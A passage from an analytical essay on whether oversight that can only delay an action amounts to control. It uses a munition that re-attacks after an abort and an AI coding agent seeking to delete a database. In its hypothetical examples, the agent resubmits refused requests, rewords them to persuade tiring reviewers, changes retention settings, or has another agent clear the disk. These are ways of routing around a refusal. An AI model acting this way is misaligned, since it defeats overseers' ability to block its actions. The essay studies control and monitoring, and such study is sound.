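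The comparison with a headwind also leaves out the operator's judgment. She called off the attack because she doubted the match, whereas a headwind would have delayed good and bad attacks alike. A company could get the same effect as a headwind without an engineer by delaying every deletion by five hours. Suppose its agents propose 100 deletions a month and five are mistakes. An engineer who holds only ten, including four of the mistakes, provides four fifths of the protection with a tenth of the waiting. She does this by choosing which deletions someone else should review.

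That contribution depends on other people. If the commander never responds to holds, the operator controls only the timing of attacks, however good her judgment is. If he does respond, he may use the time in ways she would not want, such as gathering evidence that the vehicle is a launcher after all. Her hold makes a considered decision more likely, but it does not determine what he decides. The peers who stalled the assisted dying bill also depended on others. If nine of the MPs who voted against it in September had voted for it, the bill would have gone forward, and the Lords could no longer have stopped the Commons from making it law.

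## Whether a delayed action is the same action

If the commander never responds to the operator's hold, the munition destroys the lorry at 14:17. The operator might still claim to have prevented an attack, because the one that began at 14:05 never reached its target. A critic would reply that there was only one attack and that she delayed it by twelve minutes. They agree about what happened but disagree about what counts as a single attack.

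The philosopher Lawrence Lombard argued that an event could not have happened at any time other than when it did. Bennett (1987), in *Event-causation*, illustrates this view with a wave of his hand at noon. If he had kept his hand in his pocket and waved five seconds later, that would have been a different wave. If Lombard is right, every delay prevents one event and lets another take its place. The operator would have prevented the 14:05 attack, and an engineer who refuses on Monday would prevent Monday's deletion. Any overseer who can delay an action would then be able to prevent it, and so would meet van Inwagen's condition for responsibility for an event.

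People often talk as if a delayed event were still the same event. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, recalls postponing a seminar talk from October to December instead of cancelling it, because he wanted that very event to take place. If an attack is like the talk, delaying it does not prevent it.

Lewis calls an event fragile if a small change in its time or manner would have replaced it with a different event. If attacks are fragile, delaying one by a second prevents it. So does bringing it forward, since a munition that strikes at 14:05 will never carry out the 14:17 strike. Preventing an attack in this sense does not protect the target, because an operator could do it by destroying the lorry sooner.

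### The rain and the forest fire

Bennett used a forest fire to show how badly ordinary judgments about causes fit Lombard's view. Heavy rain falls in April, and electrical storms follow in May and June. Lightning sets the forest alight in June, but without the rain the forest would have burned in May.

According to the simplest counterfactual analysis of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Together with Lombard's view, this implies that the rain caused the June fire, because without the rain a different fire would have broken out in May. Bennett argued that delaying a fire, whether by a month or a minute, is not a way of causing one, and that a theory that implies otherwise must be wrong.

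People usually count hastening an event as causing it, but not delaying it. If lightning burns down a forest that would have burned next month anyway, people still say that the lightning caused the fire. Likewise, an overseeing engineer who approves the deletion on Monday seems to have caused it, even if her colleague would have approved it on Tuesday, while one whose refusal puts it off from Monday to Tuesday does not.

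Both judgments fit the counterfactual analysis if an event could have happened earlier than it did, but not later. Bennett showed that this rule contradicts itself. He imagined two people on a wall that a wrecking ball is demolishing. In one possible situation, the first person kicks a pebble off the wall just before the ball reaches it. In the other, the second person pushes him, so his kick misses, and the ball knocks the pebble off a few seconds later.

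The kick made the pebble fall sooner, so people call it a cause of the fall. On the counterfactual analysis, the earlier fall would therefore not have happened without the kick, so the later fall that would have happened instead must be a different event. The push made the pebble fall later, so people do not call it a cause. On the same analysis, the later fall would therefore have happened even without the push. But without the push the pebble would have fallen earlier, so the earlier and later falls must be the same event, which contradicts the conclusion about the kick.

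The same contradiction arises with the database. The analysis has to treat Monday's deletion and Tuesday's as two events to conclude that Monday's approval caused the deletion, but as one event to conclude that Monday's refusal did not cause it.

Bennett considered two ways to avoid this problem. One is to apply the rule only to events that actually happen. But people also think about causes when deciding what to do, before they know what will happen, as the operator does when considering whether to press the button.

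The other way out replaces identity with a looser counterpart relation, which holds between events in different possible situations that are similar enough to stand in for one another. This relation need not run both ways, so the earlier fall could be a counterpart of the later one but not vice versa. Bennett thought this move ad hoc and doubted that any plausible relation could be one-way like this. McDonnell (2015), in *Transitivity and Proportionality in Causation*, nevertheless uses a counterpart theory of events to explain why causal claims shift with context. That idea suits the operator's case, since a technician counting attack runs may reasonably count two, while a lawyer asking what happened to the lorry counts one.

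### Bennett's change of mind

Bennett concluded that the counterfactual analysis was wrong, but he soon gave up the asymmetry between hastening and delaying that he had used against it. Lewis dates the change to a 1988 book. In *Précis of Events and their Names* (1991), Bennett treats delayers as causes that people hesitate to name. He argues that the connection between a delayer and the event it delays is ordinarily long, remote and easy to overlook. He added the word "ordinarily" after David Sanford gave him a counterexample.

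This explanation works poorly for the munition. The operator presses the button, watches the munition climb, and sees it dive again twelve minutes later. The connection between her abort and the strike is not remote, yet it still sounds wrong to say that the abort caused the strike.

Bennett had earlier criticised another attempt to explain the asymmetry by what people are reluctant to say. Suppose a nurse's therapy saves a patient from a stroke one morning, but he has one a month later. On this explanation, "the therapy caused his stroke" is true, and people reject it only because it suggests that the nurse did something bad. One possible reason it suggests this is that whatever changes the time of an event usually brings it forward, so listeners assume that the nurse brought the stroke forward. Bennett called this "blatantly false".

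Lewis, citing a 1992 paper by Penelope Mackie, offered a better explanation. A delayer often prevents an earlier version of an event that would have ruled out the later one. The rain prevented a fire in May, and a forest that had burned in May could not have burned in June. Similarly, a munition that had exploded at 14:05 could not have struck at 14:17, so the abort prevented one version of the strike and made another possible. People who think they must choose between "prevented" and "caused" choose "prevented" and overlook that the abort may have done both.

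### Influence over whether, when and how

Lewis wanted a theory that did not depend on how many events there were. He thought nobody could say how long a delay must be to replace one event with another, because speakers have never settled the matter. He started from L. A. Paul's 1998 proposal that one event depends causally on another if, without the other, it would not have happened at all or would have happened later.

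Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle would have broken later without it, while Billy's is not, because the bottle would have broken at the same moment anyway. By the same test, approving the deletion on Monday is a cause of the deletion, but the operator's abort is not a cause of the strike.

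Lewis saw no reason to treat "earlier" differently from "later", and says that Paul agreed. He also saw no reason to consider only time. Without his hanging, the Australian outlaw Ned Kelly would have died in a different manner as well as at a different time. Lewis's final account therefore covers whether, when and how an event happens. An event C influences an event E if there is a substantial range of not-too-distant variations of C, and a range of variations of E that are not all alike, such that:

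- if C₁ had happened, E₁ would have happened;
- if C₂ had happened, E₂ would have happened, and so on.

C causes E if a chain of such steps leads from C to E. The theory does not depend on whether the variations are versions of the same event or different events.

Lewis compares this test to wiggling one part of an unfamiliar machine to see what else moves. If the operator aborts half a minute later, the munition starts its new search from a different place and probably strikes at a different time. If she does nothing, it strikes at 14:05. Her abort therefore influences the strike and is one of its causes. The engineer's refusal likewise influences when the database disappears, and may influence how, if the agent then changes a retention setting so that the records expire.

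Lewis accepts results of this kind. Doctors treated Kelly's wounds so that he would live to be hanged, and Lewis counts them among the joint causes of his death by hanging. He takes the same view of failed attempts at prevention. In an example from Michael McDermott, a man will get an electric shock if two switches point the same way. The man's friend controls one switch and his enemy controls the other. The friend sees that the enemy's switch points left and turns his own to the right. The enemy then turns his to the right too, and the man gets the shock. Lewis holds that the friend's move is one of the causes of the shock, though he admits to some ambivalence.

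Critics object that defining causation as influence counts too many things as causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of a victim who swallows poison on a full stomach and so dies more slowly. His dinner influenced when and how he died. We would ordinarily say that it caused his death to be slow, but not that it caused his death. Similarly, the operator seems to have caused the strike's delay but not the strike itself.

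Lewis usually replies to such objections that influence comes in degrees and that people rightly ignore tiny amounts, such as the gravitational pull of Billy's rock on Suzy's. But twelve minutes is not tiny for a munition with an hour of fuel, so he has to insist that the operator was a cause, however odd that sounds.

### Events that happen in spite of a delay

A more recent explanation of the asymmetry is based on how easily an event could have failed to happen. An event is secure at a given time if things would have had to be very different at that time for it not to happen. A footballer's goal into an empty net in training is secure, but a goal from a difficult free kick is not. On this account, people call something a cause of a later event only if the event would have been less secure without it. If the event would have been more secure without it, they say the event happened in spite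 of it.

This fits the forest fire. Without the April rain, the forest could have caught fire in May or, failing that, in June. The rain removed the first opportunity and made the fire less secure, so the forest burned in spite of the rain. But when lightning starts a fire in a dry forest in May, the fire would have been less secure without that lightning, because only the June lightning could then have started one.

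The munition also had two opportunities to destroy the lorry. If the operator had not aborted the 14:05 attack and something else had interrupted it, the munition would have searched again. Once she pressed the button, one more interruption, such as a recall or the lorry driving away, would have saved the lorry. So the munition destroyed the lorry in spite of her abort, just as the company loses its records on Tuesday in spite of Monday's refusal.

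The proposal also explains why people call some delayers causes. A snakebite would have killed a man within two hours, but he receives an antidote and dies twelve hours later from a reaction to it. The antidote delayed his death but also caused it. It made his death more secure, because he faced two dangers instead of one.

A badly designed refusal could work like the antidote. Suppose refusing a deletion moves the database to a quarantine folder that another program empties every Friday. The engineer's refusal then delays the loss of the records but also helps cause it.

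Other delays do not change how secure the outcome is. If a signal lever sends a train along a slightly longer track to the same station, the train arrives five minutes later, but its arrival is no less secure, so the lever seems irrelevant to whether it arrives. A ten-minute hold is similar if the munition is sure to attack afterwards and nobody can use the time to stop it.

This account relies on intuitions about which possible situations are close to the actual one, and it compares degrees of security without measuring them. It is also not an account of control, since rain can make a forest fire less secure without controlling anything.

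### Causing the strike and controlling it

Causing the 14:17 strike is different from controlling it. On Lewis's account, the operator was one of the strike's causes, just as the friend in McDermott's example was one of the causes of the shock. But the friend did not control whether the man received the shock, and the operator did not control whether the munition destroyed the lorry. Lewis gives a similar account of Frankfurt's examples. Applied to Sam, the assassin with an unused device in his brain, it implies that his state of mind caused the shooting, although no change in it would have changed the result.

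A person can also have control without acting. A commander who could recall the munition but does nothing controls whether it strikes. Philosophers may disagree about whether his inaction caused the strike. Lewis would say it did, because he counts absences as causes, but whichever view is right, the commander had the power to stop the strike.

Control depends on what would happen under each choice open to a person, so it does not matter how we count the events. Even if the delayed strike counts as a different strike, the operator could only decide whether the lorry was still there at 14:10, not whether it survived the mission.

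In his later work, Bennett gives a reason to ask about facts like these. He complains that moral philosophers have done harm by asking about people's actions, which are events, instead of facts about how people behave. He also points out that we ordinarily think "if she hadn't waved", not "if that wave of hers hadn't occurred". The first thought does not require us to decide which other waves would have counted as the same one.

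The manufacturer may be counting correctly by its own rules when it calls the second attack a separate engagement, but that does not make the lorry any safer. If a rule requires only that operators can end an engagement, the manufacturer can satisfy it by choosing how to count engagements. It could not do so if the rule barred the munition, for the rest of the mission, from attacking any target an operator had rejected.

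### Saving a life

A defender of postponement-only oversight might point out that a lifeguard who pulls a drowning man from the sea only postpones his death, since everybody dies, but we still say she saved his life. Perhaps delaying a strike by ten minutes should count as preventing it in the same sense.

Deaths are unusual, as Bennett recognised. Everyone dies exactly once, so nothing makes a person die who would otherwise never have died. Bennett kept deaths out of his examples because he found that they made philosophers suspect a trick. Lewis observed that Ned Kelly would have died sooner or later without the hanging, but would have died a different death. By that reasoning, the lifeguard prevented the man's death by drowning, and the man will die a different death later.

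Length alone doesn't separate the two cases, even though the man may live for another fifty years and the hold lasts ten minutes. Suppose a bus kills the man twelve minutes after the rescue. The lifeguard still saved him from drowning. Now suppose she leaves him on a sandbank, and the same tide carries him off and drowns him twelve minutes later. She only delayed his drowning, because the tide still endangered him, even though he lived as long as he did in the bus example.

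The operator's abort is like leaving the man on the sandbank, because the munition kept circling with the same target profile. If the munition had flown home after the abort and a stray shell had hit the lorry at 14:17, she would have prevented the munition's strike, even though the lorry would have been destroyed at the same time.

A delay can still be very valuable when the danger remains. If a drug holds back a cancer for ten years before the patient dies of it, he gains ten years of life. If the munition hits the lorry twelve minutes later, the driver may have time to finish loading and walk away. Another day with the database may let the company answer a customer's complaint. The overseer deserves credit for these benefits, but they do not show that she controlled whether the munition destroyed the lorry or the company lost its records.

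Sometimes, however, the harm an action does depends on when it happens. Suppose the target is a bridge, and the last families fleeing a town need eight more minutes to cross it. A ten-minute hold gives them enough time. The munition still destroys the bridge, but the operator objected only to killing the families, and she prevented that.

If a ceasefire begins during a delay, the delay can either prevent an attack or make it unlawful. Suppose the vehicle is a real missile launcher and a ceasefire begins at 14:15. If the munition receives notice of the ceasefire and aborts, holding the attack at 14:05 has prevented it. If the munition still attacks at 14:17, the hold has turned a lawful strike into a breach of the ceasefire. Similarly, suppose the engineer holds a deletion from eleven o'clock until one, and at noon a court orders the company to preserve its records. Her hold saves the database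 if somebody acts on the order before one, but otherwise it makes the deletion unlawful.

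## How to measure control over whether and control over when

In the court-order case, the same two-hour hold could prevent the loss of the database or only make that loss unlawful. Probabilities make such cases easier to compare.

### Two working definitions

Let T be the time when the action happens, with T = ∞ if it never happens. The overseer can choose from several strategies, such as approving at once, refusing once or refusing every time. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities under any two of these strategies.

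- Outcome control is the largest difference the choice can make to the probability that the action ever happens, or max |P₁(T < ∞) − P₂(T < ∞)|.
- Timing control is the largest difference the choice can make to the distribution of T, given that T is finite.

These are working definitions, not established measures. Outcome control ranges from 0 to 1. Timing control is easiest to interpret as a difference between average times.

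If the operator can abort only once, the munition strikes at 14:05 or at 14:17, so she has twelve minutes of timing control and no outcome control. If she can abort every attack, she must abort five times, every twelve minutes from 14:05, to prevent a strike before the fuel runs out at 15:05. If each abort independently has a 95 per cent chance of reaching the munition in time, all five succeed with probability 0.95⁵, so her outcome control is about 0.77.

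Under Himmelreich's definition, discussed earlier, a military commander has control only if their order settles the outcome in all relevantly similar situations. That corresponds to outcome control of 1, and the working definition also allows for degrees of control below 1.

The definitions measure power but not understanding. If a person has two unlabelled buttons, one of which permanently cancels the attack, her outcome control is 1 even if she doesn't know which one does so.

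Measuring control over timing also needs care, because the measure covers only actions that go ahead. Suppose a deletion is equally likely to come up at nine in the morning or five in the afternoon, and an engineer permanently refuses it in the morning but approves it in the afternoon. The engineer never delays anything, but the average time of the deletions that happen moves from one o'clock to five. A change in that average is good evidence of delay only if the action is about equally likely under each of the choices being compared.

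### A request that keeps coming back

Suppose the coding agent asks to delete the database once a day until somebody approves. If each reviewer independently approves with probability p, the chance of an approval within n requests is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At p = 0.1, the chance of at least one approval is 65 per cent after 10 requests and 99 per cent after 44. If stricter reviewers approve only one request in a hundred, the chance takes 459 requests to reach 99 per cent, and the average wait rises from 10 days to 100. But if the requests never end, an approval is eventually certain at either rate, so the extra strictness affects only when the company loses its records.

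If a refusal is binding, the first decision is final and the chance of deletion stays at 10 per cent. The engineer who makes that decision has outcome control of 1.

Refusals that bind only some of the time still help. Suppose each refusal has probability b of closing the matter for good, perhaps because some engineers also revoke the agent's permission when they refuse. The chance that the deletion ever happens is then

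p / (p + (1 − p)b)

If the chance of approval at each review is 10 per cent (p = 0.1), the action is certain to be approved eventually when no refusal is final. That chance falls to about 53 per cent if one refusal in ten is final, and to 18 per cent if half are.

Binding refusals permanently block some good requests, because reviewers make mistakes. Suppose that at each review they approve 90 per cent of harmless deletions and 10 per cent of harmful ones. If the first decision is final, 10 per cent of harmless deletions never happen. Allowing the agent to ask a second time reduces that to 1 per cent, but raises the share of harmful deletions that go through from 10 to 19 per cent. A third attempt lets through another 0.9 per cent of the harmless deletions and another 8.1 per cent of the harmful ones. One appeal may be worth having if wrongful refusals do serious damage, but further appeals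 quickly become harder to justify.

### When reviewers influence one another

The figure of 65 per cent after ten requests assumes that each reviewer decides independently. In practice, reviewers may read the log, share the same training or grow tired of the question.

Suppose each refusal halves the next reviewer's chance of approving, from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on. The chance that anyone ever approves is about 19 per cent, however long the agent keeps asking, so earlier refusals are partly binding even though no rule makes them so.

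This works only if the reviewers' caution grows quickly enough. If the chance of approval is instead 10 per cent at the first request, half of that at the second, a third of that at the third and so on, approval is still certain eventually, but it takes far longer, with even odds reached after about 530 daily requests. In general, the records may survive an unlimited number of requests if the reviewers' chances of approving add up to a finite total and none of them is certain to approve, but they will not survive if the total grows without limit.

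Reviewers can also agree because they see the same facts. An average approval rate of 10 per cent might mean that all reviewers would approve the same tenth of deletions and reject the rest, in which case asking again would not change the decision. In a less extreme case, no reviewer would ever approve half of the agent's plans, and each reviewer has a 20 per cent chance of approving any of the others. The average at the first request is still 10 per cent, but the chance of approval within ten requests is 45 per cent instead of 65, and further requests can never raise it above 50.

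Influence can also work in the agent's favour. If the agent learns to word its requests more persuasively, or the reviewers tire, so that the chance of approval rises by one percentage point with each request, the agent has a 79 per cent chance of at least one approval within ten requests. A company that knows only its average approval rate therefore cannot tell how likely repeated requests are to succeed. It also needs to know what happens when an agent resubmits requests that reviewers have already refused. The evidence on AI agents, discussed later, can partly answer this.

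### When the opportunity can close

Most opportunities do not last forever. The company may move its data elsewhere or close the agent's task, and the lorry may drive away. Suppose requests arrive at random at an average rate r, and the opportunity ends at random at rate m. Approvals then arrive at rate rp. Whether the action ever happens depends on which comes first, an approval or the end of the opportunity, so its probability is

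rp / (rp + m)

With one request a day, a 10 per cent chance of approval and an opportunity that lasts ten days on average, r = 1, p = 0.1 and m = 0.1, so the chance of deletion is one half.

| Arrangement | Chance that the deletion ever happens |
|---|---|
| One request a day on average, 10% approval | 50% |
| Reviewers approve only 5% | 33% |
| The agent asks only once a week on average | 12.5% |
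| The agent cannot ask during the first week | 25% |
| The agent asks ten times a day on average | 91% |

Both strictness and delay now affect whether the deletion happens. A hold of d days before the first request multiplies the chance of deletion by e^(−md), the probability that the opportunity is still open when the hold ends. A week's hold roughly halves the chance. In the model with unlimited requests, the same hold would not have affected whether the deletion happened.

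The rate m can also be the rate of discovering evidence that leads somebody to cancel, as in the earlier example of the five-hour hold. If nothing can close the opportunity, m is zero and deletion is again certain.

The model also shows why the average time of completed actions is a poor measure of how strict the reviewers are. In the first row of the table, completed deletions take five days on average. If reviewers became so strict that they almost never approved, that average would rise only to about ten days, because approvals that would have come later would come after the opportunity had closed. An inspector who looked only at completed deletions would see that they took about five days longer, but would miss that the reviewers had prevented nearly all deletions.

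### The choice of time horizon

Whether a hold counts as prevention or postponement depends on the period considered, or horizon. In the repeated-request model with one request every day, if the first engineer approves, the company loses the database that day. If she refuses, the database survives to the end of the horizon only if everyone after her also refuses. Her outcome control over a horizon of n requests is therefore 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which falls by 10% with each additional request.

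| Horizon | Chance of approval if nobody's refusal binds | First engineer's outcome control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 request | 10% | 1.00 |
| 7 requests | 52% | 0.53 |
| 10 requests | 65% | 0.39 |
| 44 requests | 99% | 0.01 |

A supplier could make any hold appear to be prevention by reporting its effect over a shorter period than the hold itself.

One safeguard is to plot outcome control as a curve across all horizons. For a pure delay, the curve rises and then returns to zero, and the area under it equals the average length of the delay. For the operator's single abort, the curve stays at 1 for twelve minutes and then drops to 0. The first engineer's refusal postpones the deletion by ten days on average, and her column would add up to the same figure if the table covered every possible number of requests. With a binding refusal, the curve stays at 1 and the area grows without limit.

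If an organisation needs a single figure, the horizon should match how long the reason for the objection lasts. This is eight minutes for the families crossing the bridge and seven years for the rule on customer records. The operator's doubt about the lorry has no fixed length, so the safest horizon is the longest time the munition could remain able to attack.

### Events with a deadline

Control engineers make a similar distinction between stopping an event and delaying it. They describe a machine as a series of separate events, such as "match found" or "attack begins", and design a supervisor that restricts which events can occur. Brandin and Wonham added time to this theory in 1994, and *Supervision Localization of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2013) sets out their framework.

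Each event has a lower and an upper time bound. The lower bound typically represents a delay in communication or in enforcing control. The upper bound is often a hard legal or physical deadline. An event with a finite upper bound is "prospective" and must happen when its countdown reaches zero, if it is still possible then. An event with no upper bound is "remote" and may never happen.

The framework also treats each tick of the clock as an event. When the countdown of a prospective event reaches zero, the clock cannot tick again until something happens. The supervisor may disable certain events, called "prohibitible". Zhang and colleagues require these all to be remote, because disabling an event usually means preventing it indefinitely, which makes no sense for an event that must happen by a deadline.

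An attack under a veto window is prospective, because the window sets an upper bound on when it occurs. A deletion at an approval gate is remote, because the agent may wait forever for approval. A remote deletion is prohibitible only if the engineer can also disable it. If a second agent can clear the disk with its own permissions, the engineer cannot prevent the loss of the records, even though that loss has no deadline.

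The restriction to remote events is partly a modelling choice. *Bounded-Time Nonblocking Supervisory Control of Timed Discrete-Event Systems* (2024) allows any event other than the tick to be prohibitible. A designer could likewise give the operator a button that permanently cancels a countdown. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, that design would no longer have a true deadline.

A supervisor can also prevent an event that it cannot disable, by forcing another event to happen first. An event is "forcible" if the supervisor can make it occur before the next tick of the clock. Suppose the munition's countdown stands at three ticks and the operator can force a recall. If she does, the munition turns for home before the countdown ends, and the attack is no longer possible.

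In *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*, Reniers and Cai (2024) add forcing to the older theory without clocks, in which the supervisor only enables and disables events and the machine determines which enabled event takes place. They let the supervisor force certain events to occur before ones it cannot control, and give an algorithm that finds the least restrictive supervisor that works. They tried the approach on two small case studies. For human oversight, this means a weak veto matters less if the overseer has another command that makes the action impossible.

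If she has no such command, under the theory the decision has to come earlier. Engineers start with a specification, such as "the munition never attacks a target that the operator has rejected", and compute the largest set of behaviours that satisfies it and that a supervisor can enforce. If nobody can disable the attack or force a recall once the munition has found a match, the supervisor has to disable an earlier event that it does control. In the lorry case, that may be the launch.

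### Monitors that can only delay

*Runtime Enforcement of Timed Properties Revisited* (Pinisetty, Falcone and colleagues, 2014) describes a monitor placed between a source of events and their receiver, such as between users and a server. The monitor is a "time retardant", meaning that it can delay events but cannot create, drop or reorder them. Its output must satisfy a given rule, and it must release events as soon as the rule allows.

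Delay alone can enforce a minimum time between events. One published example requires at least five time units between any two requests. A monitor receives requests at times 4 and 5, passes on the first immediately and holds the second until time 9. Similarly, an overseer who can only postpone actions could keep a munition's attacks at least ten minutes apart, or prevent any deletion within a day of the request.

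Their next example concerns the order of events as well as the timing. Grants of a resource must alternate with releases, starting with a grant, and each release must come 15 to 20 time units after its grant. The monitor receives a grant at time 3 and a release at time 13, which is too soon. It corrects the interval by passing on the grant at 13 and the release at 28. A second grant arrives at 16, and the monitor holds it while waiting for the matching release. A third grant arrives at 21. Delay can't put a release between the second and third grants, so the monitor passes on nothing more after time 28.

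The monitor therefore never breaks the rule, but only because it can hold events forever. Holding a faulty event forever prevents it, but also blocks everything queued behind it. An operator whose holds expire has less power. She can enforce a minimum delay before the munition attacks the lorry, but she cannot enforce a rule that it never does.

*Runtime Enforcement of Regular Timed Properties by Suppressing and Delaying Events* describes monitors that can also discard an event when no delay would be appropriate, and says this may let a system run for longer. In the example, such a monitor could drop the extra grant and carry on with the rest. A binding refusal similarly lets the agent get on with its other work. Holding events forever also requires storage, and Pinisetty and Jéron point out that a real monitor has only finite memory.

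Waiting can also spoil an acceptable action. Another of Pinisetty and colleagues' rules says that, every ten time units, a request must arrive within the first five and a grant must follow. The monitor receives a request at time 3 and a grant at time 7, which satisfies the rule. But it cannot release the request until a grant is certain to follow, and by time 7 the deadline for the request has passed, so it releases nothing. The cause is a deadline combined with information that arrives too late, and Pinisetty and colleagues add that limiting the monitor to delays has nothing to do with it. The commander has the same problem with deadlines and late information when he wants confirmation that a vehicle is a launcher before it fires.

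These results assume that delaying an event does not affect what its source does next. That assumption suits network traffic better than AI agents, because an agent may respond to a hold by rewording its request or trying another route. *Enforcement of (Timed) Properties with Uncontrollable Events* examines which rules a monitor can still enforce when there are some events it can neither delay nor intercept.

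### A system that stops and then resumes

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, offer a formal account of control over an AI system that people may want to shut down. In their model, the system acts, a human either requests a shutdown or does not, and the system decides how to respond. H = 0 means that the human requests a shutdown, S = 0 means that the system and any subagents it created have shut down, and U is the value of the result to the human. A system is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

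- Obedience: if the human requests a shutdown, the system shuts down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the system ensures that the human requests a shutdown whenever that would give a better expected result than letting it continue.
- Caution: the expected value of U if the system shuts down is at least zero, zero being a neutral level.

Caution is meant to stop a system from making itself indispensable. If switching it off would cause a disaster, even an attentive person might never do it.

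They also define a test called non-obstruction, based on what would happen if people changed their minds. A system passes if, across a range of possible human values and behaviour, people expect to do at least as well as they would if it shut down. Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to passing this test for every change in values and behaviour that leaves the human's vigilance intact.

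The model has one variable for the shutdown request and one for whether the system shut down, but none for how long it stays off. So whether the munition passes depends on what S = 0 means. Let U be −100 if the munition destroys the timber lorry and 0 otherwise. Suppose the operator presses abort at 14:05, the munition strikes at 14:17, and the delay makes no other difference.

| Test | "Shut down" means breaking off the attack at 14:05 | "Shut down" means staying out of action |
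|---|---|---|
| Obedience | Pass | Fail |
| Vigilance | Pass | Pass |
| Caution | Fail | Pass |
| Non-obstruction | Pass | Fail |

In the middle column, if breaking off the attack counts as a shutdown, a shutdown and an uninterrupted attack both give −100. Requesting a shutdown is therefore no better than doing nothing, and an operator who never requested one would count as vigilant. The munition also passes the non-obstruction test, because that test compares it with a shutdown that does not save the lorry. Only the caution condition reveals the problem, because a shutdown after which the munition still destroys the lorry has an expected value of −100, well below neutral.

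The reading in the right-hand column fits Carey and Everitt's text better. Their running example is a chatbot, and they say it could fail to shut down when asked by opening a new window to continue the conversation. They write that an ideal shutdown ends a system's influence on the world and responsibly returns control to the user. A munition that resumes its search by itself does neither. S also covers subagents, so a coding agent has not shut down if it halts while another agent it created clears the disk.

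They do suggest handling repeated decisions by treating each moment as a separate shutdown problem. The munition's behaviour at 14:05 is then one problem and its behaviour at 14:17 another. If the operator receives a warning each time and her abort always works, the munition can be obedient at every step until the fuel runs out. But suppose she believes the first abort was final and has turned to another screen. The definition of vigilance uses the system's actual future behaviour, not what she expects of it, so she should have requested a shutdown at 14:17. The munition fails because it did not ensure that she would.

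One reason Carey and Everitt give for focusing on a single request is that a system is unlikely to resist further corrections once it has shut down. That is reasonable only if the system doesn't restart itself. They acknowledge that the meaning of shutdown becomes complicated for advanced systems and has received little attention.

Obedience and outcome control can also give different results. A weapon that always shuts down, regardless of what anyone says, is perfectly obedient, but its operator has no outcome control because it never attacks, whatever she chooses. An abort that permanently stops an attack 95 per cent of the time gives her outcome control of 0.95 but fails the obedience test. Carey and Everitt defend the strict standard by arguing that any weaker one leaves possible situations in which people suffer because they failed to control the system.

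Carey and Everitt also consider "shutdown aligned" systems, which shut down whenever they should, whether or not anyone asks. A munition that reliably recognised timber lorries and left them alone would qualify, even if it ignored its operator. They prove that such a system can still obstruct people. One version of their chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she requests, yet still shuts down when that is best for her. If her values changed so that she wanted it to do as she asked, it would leave her worse off than if it had shut down. The munition might similarly serve its operator's original reasons very well but leave her unable to act on new ones.

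A shutdown is a broader command than the refusal of a single action, so these definitions must be applied to a refusal with care. The engineer wants to keep the customer records without switching off the coding agent and losing the rest of its work. For her purposes, S = 0 would have to mean that neither the agent nor anything it sets in motion destroys those records. The agent could then continue its other tasks, and could delete the records later if someone with the authority to reverse her refusal decided that it should.

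## What holds and vetoes achieve in weapon systems

Weapon crews also have to know exactly what an order to stop covers. US air-defence doctrine has three such orders. On "cease engagement", a crew breaks off its attack on one named target. On "cease fire", it stops firing but keeps tracking. Under both orders, missiles already in the air continue. Only "hold fire", an emergency order, requires the crew to keep those missiles from hitting, if that is technically possible. If a supervisor chooses the wrong order, a missile already in flight may still bring down the aircraft even though the crew obeyed.

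These orders differ in how much of an attack they affect. How long a stop lasts is a separate question, which the best-known scale of human control over weapons doesn't cover.

### Five levels of control

The table below follows the version of Sharkey's scale used in Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Filling the Empty Box*. The last two columns show what each level implies if the human does nothing and if she refuses once.

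| Level | The human's part | If she does nothing | After one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Selects the target and starts the attack | No attack | Nothing to refuse |
| 2 | Chooses among targets a program suggests | No attack | The program may suggest it again |
| 3 | Approves a target the program selected | No attack | The program may ask again |
| 4 | Watches, and can abort | Attack | The program may select it again |
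| 5 | Activates the mission | Attack | No refusal possible after activation |

Sharkey's level four, which gives a supervisor a restricted time to veto an attack, is the weakest level at which the supervisor can still influence it. The levels describe one attack at a time, so a weapon moved up to level three could still return to a target that somebody has rejected.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose levels one and two as the default, with levels that give humans less control allowed only as exceptions that states agree on internationally. Level three could be enough for a planned attack, since humans have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. It would also be the minimum for weapons that target people in places without civilians, such as the Samsung SGR-A1 sentry robot on the southern edge of the Korean demilitarised zone, so that a human can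 check whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. They would accept level four for purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS, which shoot down rockets and shells. A weapon's ability to loiter, learn or act in a swarm counts in favour of levels one and two, because it makes the weapon less predictable.

Loitering also matters for a reason they do not discuss. An interceptor has only seconds to hit a rocket, so a supervisor who blocks it for that long prevents the interception permanently, and must accept that the rocket may land. A loitering munition can stay in the air until the same hold ends and then strike. Supervisors of two level-four weapons can therefore have very different powers, even if their buttons are identical.

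### After the abort

What happens after an abort depends on whether the target stays within reach, whether the weapon searches for it again, and whether another weapon can take over the attack.

Suppose an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second takes two minutes to cross a 30-kilometre zone in which a battery can hit it. If the supervisor imposes a 20-second hold as the aircraft enters, the battery still has 100 seconds to fire, so the hold may only delay the launch. If the crew first detects the aircraft 15 seconds before it leaves the zone, the same hold lets it escape, though it may return the next day.

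Some real loitering munitions need a new human order to attack after an abort. The American manufacturer AeroVironment advertises a "wave-off and recommit" function for its Switchblade 600, which lets operators abort at any time and then attack the same target or another one on command. The invented munition above the road differs because its software decides to attack again, a design choice that loitering does not require.

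That choice matters more the longer the munition can fly. When it had an hour of fuel, the operator needed five successful aborts and had a 77 per cent chance of saving the lorry. If it could keep returning for nine hours, as long as the Harpy NG can fly, she would need 45, and her chance would fall to about 10 per cent. A longer flight gives a commander more time to respond to an objection, but if nobody responds, it only gives the weapon more attempts.

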